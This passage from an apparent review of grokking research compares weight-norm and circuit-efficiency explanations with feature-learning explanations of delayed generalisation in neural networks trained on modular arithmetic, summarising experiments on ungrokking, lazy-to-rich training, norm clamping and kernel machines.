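The toy model assumes that the general rule is more efficient. Varma and colleagues argue that in real networks this depends on the number of training examples, D. A circuit that already answers a new example correctly needs no extra weights for it, but a memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and has to change. The weight norm that the memorising circuit needs for a given score therefore grows with D, while the norm of the general rule stays the same.

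Suppose, as a simplification, that each memorised example takes its own weights with squared norm c, and that the general rule takes a squared norm of C however many examples there are. Memorising costs cD in total, so the two are equally efficient at

$$D_{\text{crit}}=\frac{C}{c}.$$

Memorising incurs a smaller weight penalty than learning the rule below this number, and a larger one above it. Memorised examples can share weights in a real network, so the penalty for memorising need not grow in exact proportion to D, but the argument requires only that it grows. The strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties equally, so it should not change the critical number.

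Varma and colleagues tested the argument on one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained networks on random answers to obtain ones that only memorised. To obtain networks that used only the rule, they trained on many pairs and kept the networks whose scores consisted almost entirely of waves in a+b−c. As predicted, for a given score, the norm of the memorising networks increased with the number of examples, while the norm of the networks that used the rule did not. The results varied considerably between random starting points, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

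The theory also implies that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. The subset size at which it happened was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They saw similar drops on most of nine other tasks.

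This result is the best evidence for the theory. Networks often forget old skills when they learn from new examples, but here the experimenters only removed examples. An account based on the whole network's norm does not obviously predict the result, because the weights were already small.

Near the critical number, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues trained networks from ten random starts at each of 20 training set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. In at least 6 of the 200 runs, test accuracy rose late and stopped partway, at 83% in one example. Many other runs stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. One of these, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed near 55% for about ten million steps and then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped.

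Partial generalisation is weaker support than ungrokking, because the theory allows it but does not require it. The experiments also show that there is no single critical number. Networks that had first learned the rule from the full table reached about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical number an oversimplified concept because a network's training history affects which circuits it finds.

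They consider their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since grokking also occurs without it. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

### Why removing a table can remove dimensions

A task from Pearce and colleagues links generalisation to the number of input directions a network uses. The network receives thirty digits, each 0 or 1, and must say whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are irrelevant to the answer but help to tell the training sequences apart, so a network that memorises uses all thirty. By the time the network generalised, weight decay had shrunk the weights from the 27 irrelevant digits almost to zero, which removed the memorised table and 27 input directions together. Training loss rose slightly just before this, because shrinking the weights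 made the network's scores a little less accurate.

The demonstration used a penalty on the absolute size of each weight, which favours zeros more strongly than ordinary weight decay does. With the ordinary penalty on squared weights, the network kept redundant neurons.

In modular addition, a memorised table has no pattern that would let many pairs share a few directions, whereas the Fourier circuit can compute the answer for every pair from a few waves. Nanda and colleagues described a cleanup phase consistent with this, in which the weights shrank as the embeddings settled on a few frequencies. The claim must be that a table needs more directions than a rule at the same norm, because even two dimensions can separate any number of answers if the weights are large enough.

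Truong and colleagues try to quantify this view with their norm-separation theory. They assume that a memorised table spreads over all p frequencies while the rule uses only K of them, and derive a minimum squared norm proportional to K. But this minimum applies to every exact fit, including the rule, so it does not prove that the table has a larger norm. The paper also gives conflicting estimates of how the gap in norm grows with p. Its measurements are more useful. The squared norm at memorisation was 7.5 to 28.5 times its value after generalisation, so the norm itself fell to between about a fifth and a third of its earlier value.

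How heavily weight decay penalises the rule also depends on how the network stores it. Pearce and colleagues found that their perceptron did not generalise on modular addition, even with weight decay, when each layer was a single matrix. It generalised once they wrote at least one of the matrices as a product of two. The general solution's matrices had high norms when multiplied out, so decay on the single matrices would have penalised that solution. This agrees with the earlier result that decay on factors favours few directions while decay on a single matrix does not. Factoring is not always necessary, though, since He and colleagues' network generalised without it.

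*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network first memorises, then generalises mainly because weight decay pushes it towards low rank. In its experiments, no low-rank solution seemed to develop without weight decay. But when networks trained on 90% of the data without decay, their effective rank still fell as they generalised. Something other than weight decay must have lowered the rank in those runs, possibly learning the rule itself.

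### The norm before the onset

If shrinking the weights causes generalisation, their norm should fall before generalisation begins. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked the norm in 20 perceptrons trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Fourteen of them had a clear gap between memorisation and generalisation, and in all 14 the norm fell steadily during the gap. When generalisation began, the norm was typically 42% of its value at memorisation. Networks whose norm fell faster also generalised sooner. Kataria conjectures that generalisation begins once the norm has fallen to between 30% and 50% of its value at memorisation.

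The weight norm can start to fall long before test accuracy improves. In one randomly chosen transformer run by Varma and colleagues, the norm peaked by step 200 and then fell, but the test loss did not start to drop until step 3,500.

Manir and Rupa recorded the weight norm in six networks, each trained once. All six generalised near the end of a long fall in the norm. In the five networks of equal width, the root-mean-square weight was between 0.016 and 0.025 when generalisation began. A ReLU network and one with a smoother activation function had nearly the same value, although the delay was 180,000 steps in one and 26,000 in the other. Manir and Rupa interpret this as a threshold that networks reach at different speeds. But the norm hardly changes near the end of its fall, so any late event would occur at a similar norm.

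The most detailed measurements come from Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained perceptrons from 12 to 16 random starts per setting and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%:

| What they varied | Norm at the onset |
|---|---|
| Share of pairs used for training, from 30% to 65% | 54.8 to 56.4 |
| Learning rate, over a tenfold range | 48.7 to 49.1 |
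| Weight decay of 0.3, 1 and 3 | 63, 55 and 49 |
| p = 29, 41, 59, 79 and 97 | 42, 48, 55, 61 and 67 |

The first two rows are impressive, especially since the time to generalisation changed sevenfold across the learning rates. The third row counts against a fixed good range. Networks under weak decay generalised at a norm of 63, but those under strong decay did not generalise until the norm fell to 49. The norm at which generalisation begins therefore depends on the balance between decay and loss as well as on the task.

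The timing also fits the simple formula only roughly. If decay alone determined the timing, ten times as much decay would shorten the wait before generalisation to a tenth. In a fit across Kataria's 297 networks that generalised, it shortened the wait to about a quarter. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* reports that the squared norm of one-layer transformers fell exponentially between memorisation and generalisation, but at only about a quarter of the rate expected from decay alone. That estimate comes from 39 runs selected because an exponential curve fitted them well.

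### Why the timing does not settle the cause

Under weight decay, the weight norm usually falls after memorisation whatever else happens, so it will have fallen before any late event. Kataria chose the tracked networks by how soon they generalised. A comparison with networks whose norms fell just as much but which never generalised would be more informative. Generalisation could also cause the norm to fall, and the direction of causation is similarly uncertain in the cleanup phase.

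Two findings show that the weight norm and generalisation do not always change together. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) copied the changes in norm from networks given extra help with the task's structure onto ordinary training, and none of 15 runs generalised. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm kept rising.

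A rising weight norm is a serious problem for the claim that networks must shrink their weights into a good range to generalise. It is less of a problem for the circuit efficiency explanation, which concerns how the norm is divided between circuits. The general rule could strengthen faster than the memorised table while both grow, but something other than explicit weight decay would then have to favour the rule.

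### How much the view claims about dimension

Liu and colleagues' account concerns only the weight norm. A network could enter the good range while still using all its directions, and the experiments on images and text do not require a fall in dimension. Truong likewise treats the timing of generalisation and the compression of the embeddings as separate questions.

Circuit efficiency implies few dimensions only if the most efficient version of the rule has few dimensions. By the earlier calculation for p = 97, the most efficient version could have 96 dimensions in a network with two decayed factors and about eight in a network with three, and both networks would generalise.

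Only the low-rank version of this view makes compression itself the cause of generalisation. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) gives it some support by showing that penalties favouring low-rank or sparse weights can also bring late generalisation, often while the Euclidean norm grows. However, Mehendale and Chopra found that forcing networks into few directions did not make them generalise sooner. Their result counts against the low-rank version but not against the arguments about norm and efficiency.

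## The view that feature learning brings both generalisation and compression

If forcing networks into few directions does not make them generalise sooner, which directions they use may matter more than how many. The opposing view therefore starts from a network's features, the quantities it computes from its inputs. On this view, learning the right features leads to compression only if those features need few dimensions. Weight decay can still matter, but mainly because it changes the features.

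### Parallelograms in the embedding

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, worked out a simple case. Their network adds the embeddings of two symbols and passes only the sum to its later layers, which they call the decoder. Suppose that

$$E_i+E_j=E_m+E_n .$$

When two pairs of embeddings have the same sum, the four embeddings form a parallelogram. The decoder receives the same vector for both pairs, so it must give the same answer to both. If the network has learned 6 + 8 from its training examples and $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, it also answers 5 + 9 correctly.

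Training creates such parallelograms if the decoder never gives the same output for two different embedding sums. Two training pairs with the same answer must then have equal embedding sums, and these equations imply others. In ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 5, for example, the pairs (0, 4) and (1, 3) give $E_0+E_4=E_1+E_3$, and the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 4) give $E_1+E_5=E_2+E_4$. Adding the equations and cancelling leaves $E_0+E_5=E_2+E_3$, so a network whose training data also includes 0 + 5 can answer 2 + 3. Eight suitable pairs out of the 21 possible are enough to space all six embeddings equally along a line, $E_k=a+kb$.

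In this case, every embedding is a combination of the two vectors a and b, so the embeddings span at most two dimensions, however many are available. This compression follows from the equations, without any penalty on weights or dimensions.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues also predicted a network's accuracy from its embeddings, without using the decoder's weights. They counted all training pairs as correct, added every unseen pair that formed a parallelogram with a training pair that had the same answer, and divided by the total number of pairs. For the numbers 0 to 9 and one-dimensional embeddings, the prediction agreed well with the measured accuracy across training sets of different sizes. This is good evidence that the layout of the embeddings accounts for the correct answers on unseen pairs.

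The method becomes too strict in higher dimensions, because two sums can differ in directions that the decoder ignores. For the task of composing permutations of three objects, its prediction was only a lower bound on the actual accuracy.

Modular addition raises a further difficulty, because the equation can hold exactly for all pairs with the same answer only if every symbol has the same embedding. The equation requires $E_{i+1}-E_i$ to be the same vector for every i, and since p such steps lead back to the starting embedding, that vector must be zero. When the embeddings lie on a circle, as in the pizza algorithm, sums for the same answer lie at different distances from the centre, and the decoder's output must not depend on that distance. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues suggest judging parallelograms by what the decoder can distinguish instead, which requires only that the later layers treat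 pairs with the same answer alike. This weaker condition still explains generalisation, but it no longer limits the number of dimensions.

Compression nonetheless occurred in their transformer for addition modulo 53. The embeddings showed no visible order during memorisation and formed a circle along their two main axes when generalisation was complete. Averaged over 100 runs, the effective number of dimensions rose until generalisation and then fell sharply. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) similarly reports that regular patterns in the similarities between embeddings were absent during memorisation and became clearer as test accuracy started to rise.

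In this account, generalisation is delayed when the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings, because it can then fit the training pairs before the embeddings become organised. Weight decay on the decoder alone made the transformer generalise much earlier, and strong dropout cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps. In the simple network, decay on the embeddings made little difference. Decay may therefore help the embeddings to organise by limiting what the decoder can memorise.

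### Lazy and rich training

A network can fit its training examples without learning new features if its weights stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$. Its output then follows the linear approximation

$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+\nabla f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In lazy training, the gradient $\nabla f(\theta_0,x)$ acts as a fixed list of features for the input x, and training changes only how they are combined. In rich training, the gradient changes as well, so the network learns new features.

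*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network memorises while it is lazy and generalises when it later learns better features. The delay between memorising and generalising is long only if the initial features suit the task badly and training starts out lazy. The training set must also be large enough for good features to generalise, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

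Their main example is a regression task with inputs of D coordinates. The right answer is half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction β. Each of the network's N units has a weight vector $w_i$ and applies a function with a linear and a quadratic part, and the network averages their outputs. The quadratic part of the output depends only on the matrix

$$M=\frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^\top .$$

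M starts close to the identity matrix, which uses all D directions equally, but an exact solution requires M to be proportional to $\beta\beta^\top$, which uses only one.

Kumar and colleagues trained this network by plain gradient descent without weight decay. At first the network used linear functions to fit the examples, because its initial features favoured them, and the test loss rose. Later, M turned towards β and the test loss fell, although the weight norm grew. Here, learning the right feature and compressing are the same change, and it happens without a penalty. But the example suits this view, because the answer depends on only one direction.

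Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the examples, so the features hardly change. A large α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. Larger initial weights had the same effect as a larger α, which supports the suspicion that slow feature learning caused the delays in Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's experiments. On handwritten digits, Kumar and colleagues removed the delay by lowering α without changing the initial weight norm, so a large initial norm is not enough to cause the delay.

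Another test kept α fixed and changed only the labels. The network generalised immediately when the labels matched its strongest initial feature, grokked when they matched its 70th strongest, and never generalised when they matched its 100th strongest. The delay therefore depends on how well the initial features fit the task, as the theory predicts.

They also found grokking without weight decay on addition modulo 23, in a network with 100 hidden units trained on 90% of the pairs. *Position* (2025), which studies simplified linear networks, goes further and treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation. It recommends smaller initial weights or larger target values to start training in the rich regime.

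On this view, weight decay can still shorten the delay. To stay lazy, a network must change its weights in a coordinated way that leaves its features intact, but decay shrinks every weight regardless. Kumar and colleagues speculate that decay therefore pushes networks out of lazy training. Boursier and colleagues likewise say that it can trigger or speed up the transition.

### The problem with transformers

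Kumar and colleagues tested this idea on Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Stronger weight decay removed the delay, and a larger α brought it back. They took this as evidence that decay and laziness work against each other.

In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) question whether α controls laziness here. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² to keep the initial speed of training constant. This works for squared error and plain gradient descent, but AdamW rescales the gradients, which largely cancels the effect of α. Under AdamW, the rule therefore changes the step size. It also changes the decay per step, because standard versions of AdamW multiply the decay setting by the learning rate.

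The size of this side effect is easy to calculate. If the rule applied in the decay experiment, the three runs differed as follows:

| α | Decay setting | Decay per step, relative to α = 1 and decay 1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | long |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 1.4 | 5 | 2.6 | long |

The decay per step alone would then explain all three outcomes. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the effect of α reversed, and larger values led to earlier generalisation.

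They also found that the transformer's features changed throughout training, with no clear lazy phase. Kumar and colleagues had already observed that the transformer soon departs from its linear approximation, and they regard the lazy-to-rich transition as sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation. The case for a distinct lazy phase is therefore much stronger for simple networks trained on squared error than for transformers. Late feature learning could still explain grokking in transformers if the features improve gradually from the start.

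Singh and colleagues provide some evidence that compression accompanies feature learning. They varied where a transformer applies layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard scale. The network generalised earliest with normalisation just before the multilayer perceptron, and the effective rank of its final internal vectors also fell earliest. Both changes came later without any normalisation. Stronger weight decay made both happen earlier. Generalisation and compression therefore go together under quite different changes to training, but these results do not show which causes the other.

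### How weight decay can strengthen features

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* gives weight decay a more precise role. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix K in which each entry is the dot product of two outputs' gradients with respect to the network's weights. If the entry is large and positive, a small gradient step that raises one output also raises the other. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of change across all the training outputs, and the eigenvalue Λ of a pattern measures how easily the network can produce it by adjusting its weights. K is constant in lazy training and changes when the network learns features.

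The theory applies to networks trained with squared error and the penalty form of decay. In a two-layer ReLU network without constant terms, shrinking all the weights by 1% lowers the output by about 2%. Let y be the strength of one pattern in the correct answers and σ the network's error in it, meaning its output minus y. The loss reduces the error at a rate Λσ, while weight decay shrinks the output y + σ:

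$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=-\Lambda\sigma-2\lambda'(y+\sigma).$$

Here λ′ is the penalty strength when the loss is half the sum of squared errors. While K stays fixed, the two effects balance at

$$\sigma=-\frac{2\lambda'}{\Lambda+2\lambda'}\,y .$$

Some error therefore remains after memorisation, and it is proportionally largest where the current features are weakest. With λ′ = 0.5, a pattern with Λ = 99 falls 1% short of its target, and one with Λ = 1 falls 50% short. The network can still answer every training pair correctly, because the right answer only has to score highest.

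The remaining error then changes the features. For a single pattern, the theory approximates this change by

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=-a\sigma-2\lambda'\Lambda,$$

where a measures how much correcting the error strengthens the pattern. Because the output falls short of its target, σ is negative and the first term makes Λ grow. The second term is the direct shrinking by weight decay. If the error adjusts much faster than the features, substituting its balanced value gives

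$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\lambda'\Big(\frac{ay}{\Lambda+2\lambda'}-\Lambda\Big).$$

The whole right-hand side is proportional to λ′, so without decay the error would vanish and the features would stop changing. Decay makes patterns that belong to the task grow towards a positive strength and patterns with y = 0 shrink to zero. For example, with λ′ = 0.15 and a = y = 1, a pattern that starts at Λ = 0.25 grows to 0.86, and the share of its target that the network reproduces rises from 45% to 74%.

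In this theory, weight decay is a cause of feature learning because it maintains the error that strengthens useful features. In the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained without decay, there was error because the fit was still incomplete.

This mechanism overlaps with norm minimisation, because weak weight decay keeps the network a small distance from the zero-loss set, and that distance corresponds to the remaining error. The two theories can therefore describe the same slow movement, although Musat's simulation shows that norm minimisation can produce circles while the fit stays exact. They also differ on why the new solutions are better, which norm minimisation explains by smaller weights and feature learning by features that match the task.

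The theory assumes that a is positive, so correcting an error strengthens the corresponding feature. This assumption agrees with the growth seen in trained networks, but the theory does not derive it. The theory also models one pattern at a time and ignores interactions between patterns.

It also does not explain why transformers keep only a few frequencies. The target of modular addition contains every frequency at equal strength, so the equation alone gives no reason to drop any. Weight decay compresses by removing patterns irrelevant to the task, but the frequencies that transformers discard are all relevant.

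### Testing the theory on 7,560 networks

To test these predictions, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* uses its grid of networks for addition modulo 23, which combines 84 learning rates with 90 decay strengths. Each network had 256 hidden units and trained for 24,000 steps on 368 of the 529 pairs. All started from the same weights. The paper sorts the runs into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Definition | Typical conditions |
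|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Training accuracy ends above 90%, test accuracy does not | Low product of learning rate and decay |
| Grokking | Both end above 90% | Intermediate product |
| Forgetting | Training accuracy passes 90% but ends below it | Strong decay |
| No fitting | Training accuracy never passes 90% | Very high learning rate or very strong decay |

(The definition of grokking here does not require a delay.)

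Among the networks that generalised, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% was inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, as predicted. The same rule held across a grid of 1,890 transformers for the step at which test accuracy reached 80%. The median step was 0.92 divided by the product, so it would be about 9,200 for a product of 0.0001.

This is strong evidence for the timescale. As with Kim's perceptron, however, timing alone cannot show that features changed, and the paper acknowledges this. The predicted boundary between memorisation and grokking is also less informative than its close fit suggests. To match the data, the researchers had to slow predicted growth about 25-fold. Their fitted values for the feature's starting strength and the strength needed to generalise differ by only 0.03%. They treat these values as fitting constants, so the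 boundary does not show how much the features grew.

Direct measurements of the kernel are more convincing. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, wave patterns in the kernel kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already high for much of that time.

The researchers then changed the kernel deliberately. They trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair sharing the same initial weights and training examples. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained network. Both then trained in the same way, without the penalty. The networks that had started with the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

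This supports the claim that better features cause earlier generalisation. However, the borrowed kernel describes how the answers relate to one another, so it gives the network some information about the rule itself. The penalty may also have helped by changing the weights in other ways.

### Fourier features without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, separated feature learning from weight decay completely. They used kernel machines, which predict an answer from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity and so cannot learn features. The researchers added feature learning by repeating three steps:

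1. Fit the training examples exactly with the current measure of similarity.
2. Calculate how sensitive the fitted answers are to each direction of the input, averaged over the training examples.
3. Stretch the inputs along the directions that matter most, and fit again.

This procedure, called a recursive feature machine, has no network weights, gradient descent or weight decay. Its training loss is zero in every round.

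On addition modulo 61, test accuracy stayed close to zero and test loss barely changed for about eight rounds. Accuracy then rose rapidly to 100%. The matrix of sensitivities had been changing gradually since the first rounds. In its final form, the block that links the first symbol to the second was circulant, meaning that each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. The link between two symbols a and b then depends only on their difference modulo p. (In some cases it depended on their sum instead.)

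Circulant matrices are closely related to the circles in trained networks because the eigenvectors of these matrices are Fourier waves. Mallinar and colleagues provide theoretical evidence that kernel machines with circulant features use a Fourier method to add. They also found similar circulant patterns in the weights of neural networks trained on the same tasks.

Mallinar and colleagues also supplied such features from the start by multiplying the inputs by random circulant matrices. Ordinary kernel machines then learned modular arithmetic easily, and neural networks needed far less training. A random circulant matrix generally contains every frequency, each at a random strength, so the features that helped were regular but not low-dimensional. They note that the learned features are not low-rank either.

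These experiments are the best evidence that the right features are enough for sudden generalisation, even with no loss left to reduce and no weights to shrink. They also count against a simple version of the view, that feature learning always brings compression. But the procedure amplifies important directions by design, so it does not show that ordinary gradient descent would find them without weight decay.

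### Features that improve while the loss is flat

Neural networks trained on cross-entropy always have some error left to drive changes in their features. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* examines what happens when this error hardly changes. The experiment followed 20 networks with 512 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 31, from step 4,500 to step 12,000, a period chosen in advance. The networks answered every training example correctly throughout, and their training loss varied by less than 8%, while their accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

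To test the features separately from the output layer, the researchers repeatedly fitted a new output layer to the hidden units, using only the training pairs. They did not put this layer into the network. It reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did. The hidden features could therefore support the general rule well before the network's own output layer fully used them.

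The researchers also measured the share of the variation in hidden activity that depends only on a+b. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even the maximum-margin solution for squaring neurons would have a share of only 0.4, because those neurons also produce waves in a−b, 2a and 2b. Weight decay could raise the share by shrinking unrelated activity, so the increase does not necessarily mean that new features formed.

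The training method was also unusual. Apart from weight decay, it moved each layer's weights a fixed distance at every step, however small the gradient, so a flat loss did not slow them down. The result shows that substantial feature learning can happen while the training loss is flat, but not how common this is under AdamW.

### Weight decay as a threshold

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* uses the training data to derive why the useful features should be waves, which none of the accounts above explains. If the first symbol is a, the answer is always the second symbol shifted by a places, so a table of second symbols against answers is a shift matrix. The matrices for all values of a have the Fourier waves as their eigenvectors. While the weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through these tables, so each frequency in a neuron grows separately.

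Only waves that start above the threshold set by weight decay can then compete within a neuron, and stronger decay raises this threshold. Decay therefore selects which waves form in each neuron before there is a finished circuit to clean up.

The researchers tested four strengths of decay on networks in which 10% of the training pairs had random labels:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
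|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | Accuracy of zero |
| 0.0001 | Almost all learned | Almost all memorised | Almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Generalised |
| 0.001 | Did not converge | Did not converge | Did not converge |

The failure at the strongest decay is consistent with a threshold, since too few waves may have been able to grow. The network with a decay of 0.0001 is more useful for comparing the two rival views, because it answered almost all unseen pairs correctly while still reproducing the random labels, which no general rule could predict. It had learned the rule while keeping some of what it had memorised, so generalisation does not require weight decay to erase the memorised answers first.

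## Whether the weights have to shrink

Weight decay usually reduces the weight norm whether or not generalisation requires it, so experiments that control the norm directly are more informative than observations that it fell. A network with a fixed or rising norm should keep memorising if it has to shrink its weights to generalise, but should still be able to generalise if it only has to learn the right features.

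### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues recorded the norm at which their perceptrons usually generalise, then trained the same kind of perceptron with its norm held at a fixed multiple of that value. They used p = 59, 40% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1. In ordinary training, test accuracy reached 90% at a norm of about 54.6. To hold the norm at the chosen value, they multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor after every update, starting at a fixed step after memorisation. They trained from 16 random starts at each setting, for up to 30,000 steps.

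| Held norm relative to the usual one | Norm | Median steps to generalise, learning rate 0.001 | Median steps, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

(The figure of 27,925 is slightly too low, because a few of those runs had not generalised when training ended.)

The networks generalised at all four norms, so the usual value is not a threshold they have to reach. This counts against Manir and Rupa's interpretation of the similar norms at which their networks generalised. But a higher norm delayed generalisation, by a factor of 19 between the top and bottom rows. In a finer sweep at the lower learning rate, the median time T followed

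$$T \propto e^{7.6\rho}$$

for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one. Each extra 10% of the usual norm therefore roughly doubled the wait. At 1.30 the wait was about 30% shorter than the formula predicts. The exponent was similar for p = 41, 53, 59 and 71. For p = 31, networks held at 0.85 memorised but did not generalise in the time allowed, so the norm can also be too low.

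Such results can depend on the step limit. At the lower learning rate, no network held at 1.30 generalised within 20,000 steps. Truong and colleagues at first concluded from runs of that length that a high norm prevents generalisation, but when they allowed 160,000 steps, every network at this setting generalised.

A higher norm also makes each update smaller relative to the weights, which could slow learning by itself, but not enough to explain the delay. The norm rises by 53% between the top and bottom rows, so a step of the same size becomes about a third smaller relative to the weights. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

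Weight decay has almost no effect in the clamped runs, because AdamW shrinks all the weights in these matrices by the same fraction and the clamp immediately undoes the shrinking. The networks therefore generalised without a falling norm or effective weight decay, although the clamp also stopped their weights from growing. This result is compatible with the circuit efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues. At a fixed norm, a network can still lower its loss by moving norm from the memorised table to the general rule, if the rule produces larger scores for the same norm.

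### Limits of the effect

A brief change in the norm had little effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the usual norm, then let training continue freely, the norm drifted back and the median time stayed within about 15% of the median for untouched networks. The effect of a low initial norm faded in the same way. By contrast, when they held the norm fixed throughout training, the time varied by a factor of 7.3 over the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15. This agrees with Omnigrok, where holding a transformer's norm at a small value removed most of its delay on modular addition.

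The faster generalisation at low norms is indistinguishable from the effect of stronger regularisation. Truong and colleagues also trained unclamped networks with weight decays from 1 to 8. Stronger decay lowered the norm at the onset and made generalisation earlier, and the networks clamped at low norms fell on the same curve.

They argue that the delay at high norms is different, because no strength of weight decay produces those slow, high-norm states. This is doubtful, since the comparison included no decay weaker than 1. Their networks with a decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of 63, about the same as the clamp at 1.15. They also tested sparse parity, a task like the one Pearce and colleagues used with thirty digits, and found that weaker decay did reproduce the delay at high norms. The clamp still shows that the norm affects speed, because the runs in each column of the table differ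 only in their norm.

The effect also depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalisation, clamping any one group of weights changed the time to generalise by at most a factor of about two, and the choice of group made little difference. The size of the weights before a normalisation step has little effect on the scores. Only the unembedding, which comes after the last normalisation, had a consistent norm when generalisation began.

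When Truong and colleagues removed layer normalisation, the delay returned and increased more steeply with the norm. The median time rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 6,608 at the usual norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times that norm. The norm therefore controls speed when it sets the size of the scores.

### Generalising while the norm rises

*When Data Falls Short* reports transformers that generalised while their norm rose freely, but with help from a teacher network. The researchers first trained the teacher on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it generalised. They then used distillation, training a student network on the same operation modulo 107 with a loss that also penalised differences between its output probabilities and the teacher's. With only 20% of the table, ordinary training did not generalise within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. The students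 generalised in both cases, though weight decay improved their final accuracy.

The teacher had already learned the rule for another modulus, so it may have passed on part of the solution. When transformers were trained on 30% of the table with no teacher, they generalised with weight decay but not without it, at least within 15,000 steps. A network can therefore reach the general rule while its norm rises, but these experiments do not show that it would do so equally well without a teacher.

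According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, also found late generalisation on real data, using handwritten digits and film reviews, without weight decay and with a rising norm. Golechha concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it. The observation rules out a falling norm as a general requirement, but the norm could still affect how quickly generalisation occurs. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes late generalisation on handwritten digits under cross-entropy entirely to changes in the norm, but maintains that such changes are not necessary in every case.

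Other penalties can also replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, perceptrons learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs. They generalised late whether the penalty was on the squared weights, the sum of the weights' absolute values, or the nuclear norm. With the penalty on absolute values, the ordinary weight norm rose while the network generalised. The sum of absolute values can fall while the norm rises if the weights become concentrated in fewer entries. For example, changing four weights from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 0, 0, 0) lowers the sum from 4 to 3 and raises the norm from 2 to 3.

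By the paper's main theorem, such penalties act on the same slow timescale as weight decay. If training can fit the data without moving far from its starting point, it first fits the data and then lowers the penalised quantity over on the order of 1/(αβ) further steps, where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. Whether the network then generalises depends on whether the penalty favours the right solution.

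One example is recovering a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 linear measurements. With a penalty on absolute values, training recovers the right list after a long delay. A penalty on squares also causes a late, sudden drop in the error, but the answer remains wrong, which the paper calls "grokking without understanding". The answer is wrong because the list with the smallest sum of squares that fits the measurements is always a combination of the 30 measurement vectors, and the true list generally is not.

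These results show that reducing quantities other than the squared norm can also bring late generalisation. They are weaker evidence that networks need no regularisation at all, since most of the successful runs used a penalty suited to the task.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

If networks do not need weight decay, it is puzzling that Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace such failures to rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For the right answer y, the softmax gives

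$$\frac{1}{1+s},\qquad s=\sum_{c\ne y}e^{z_c-z_y}.$$

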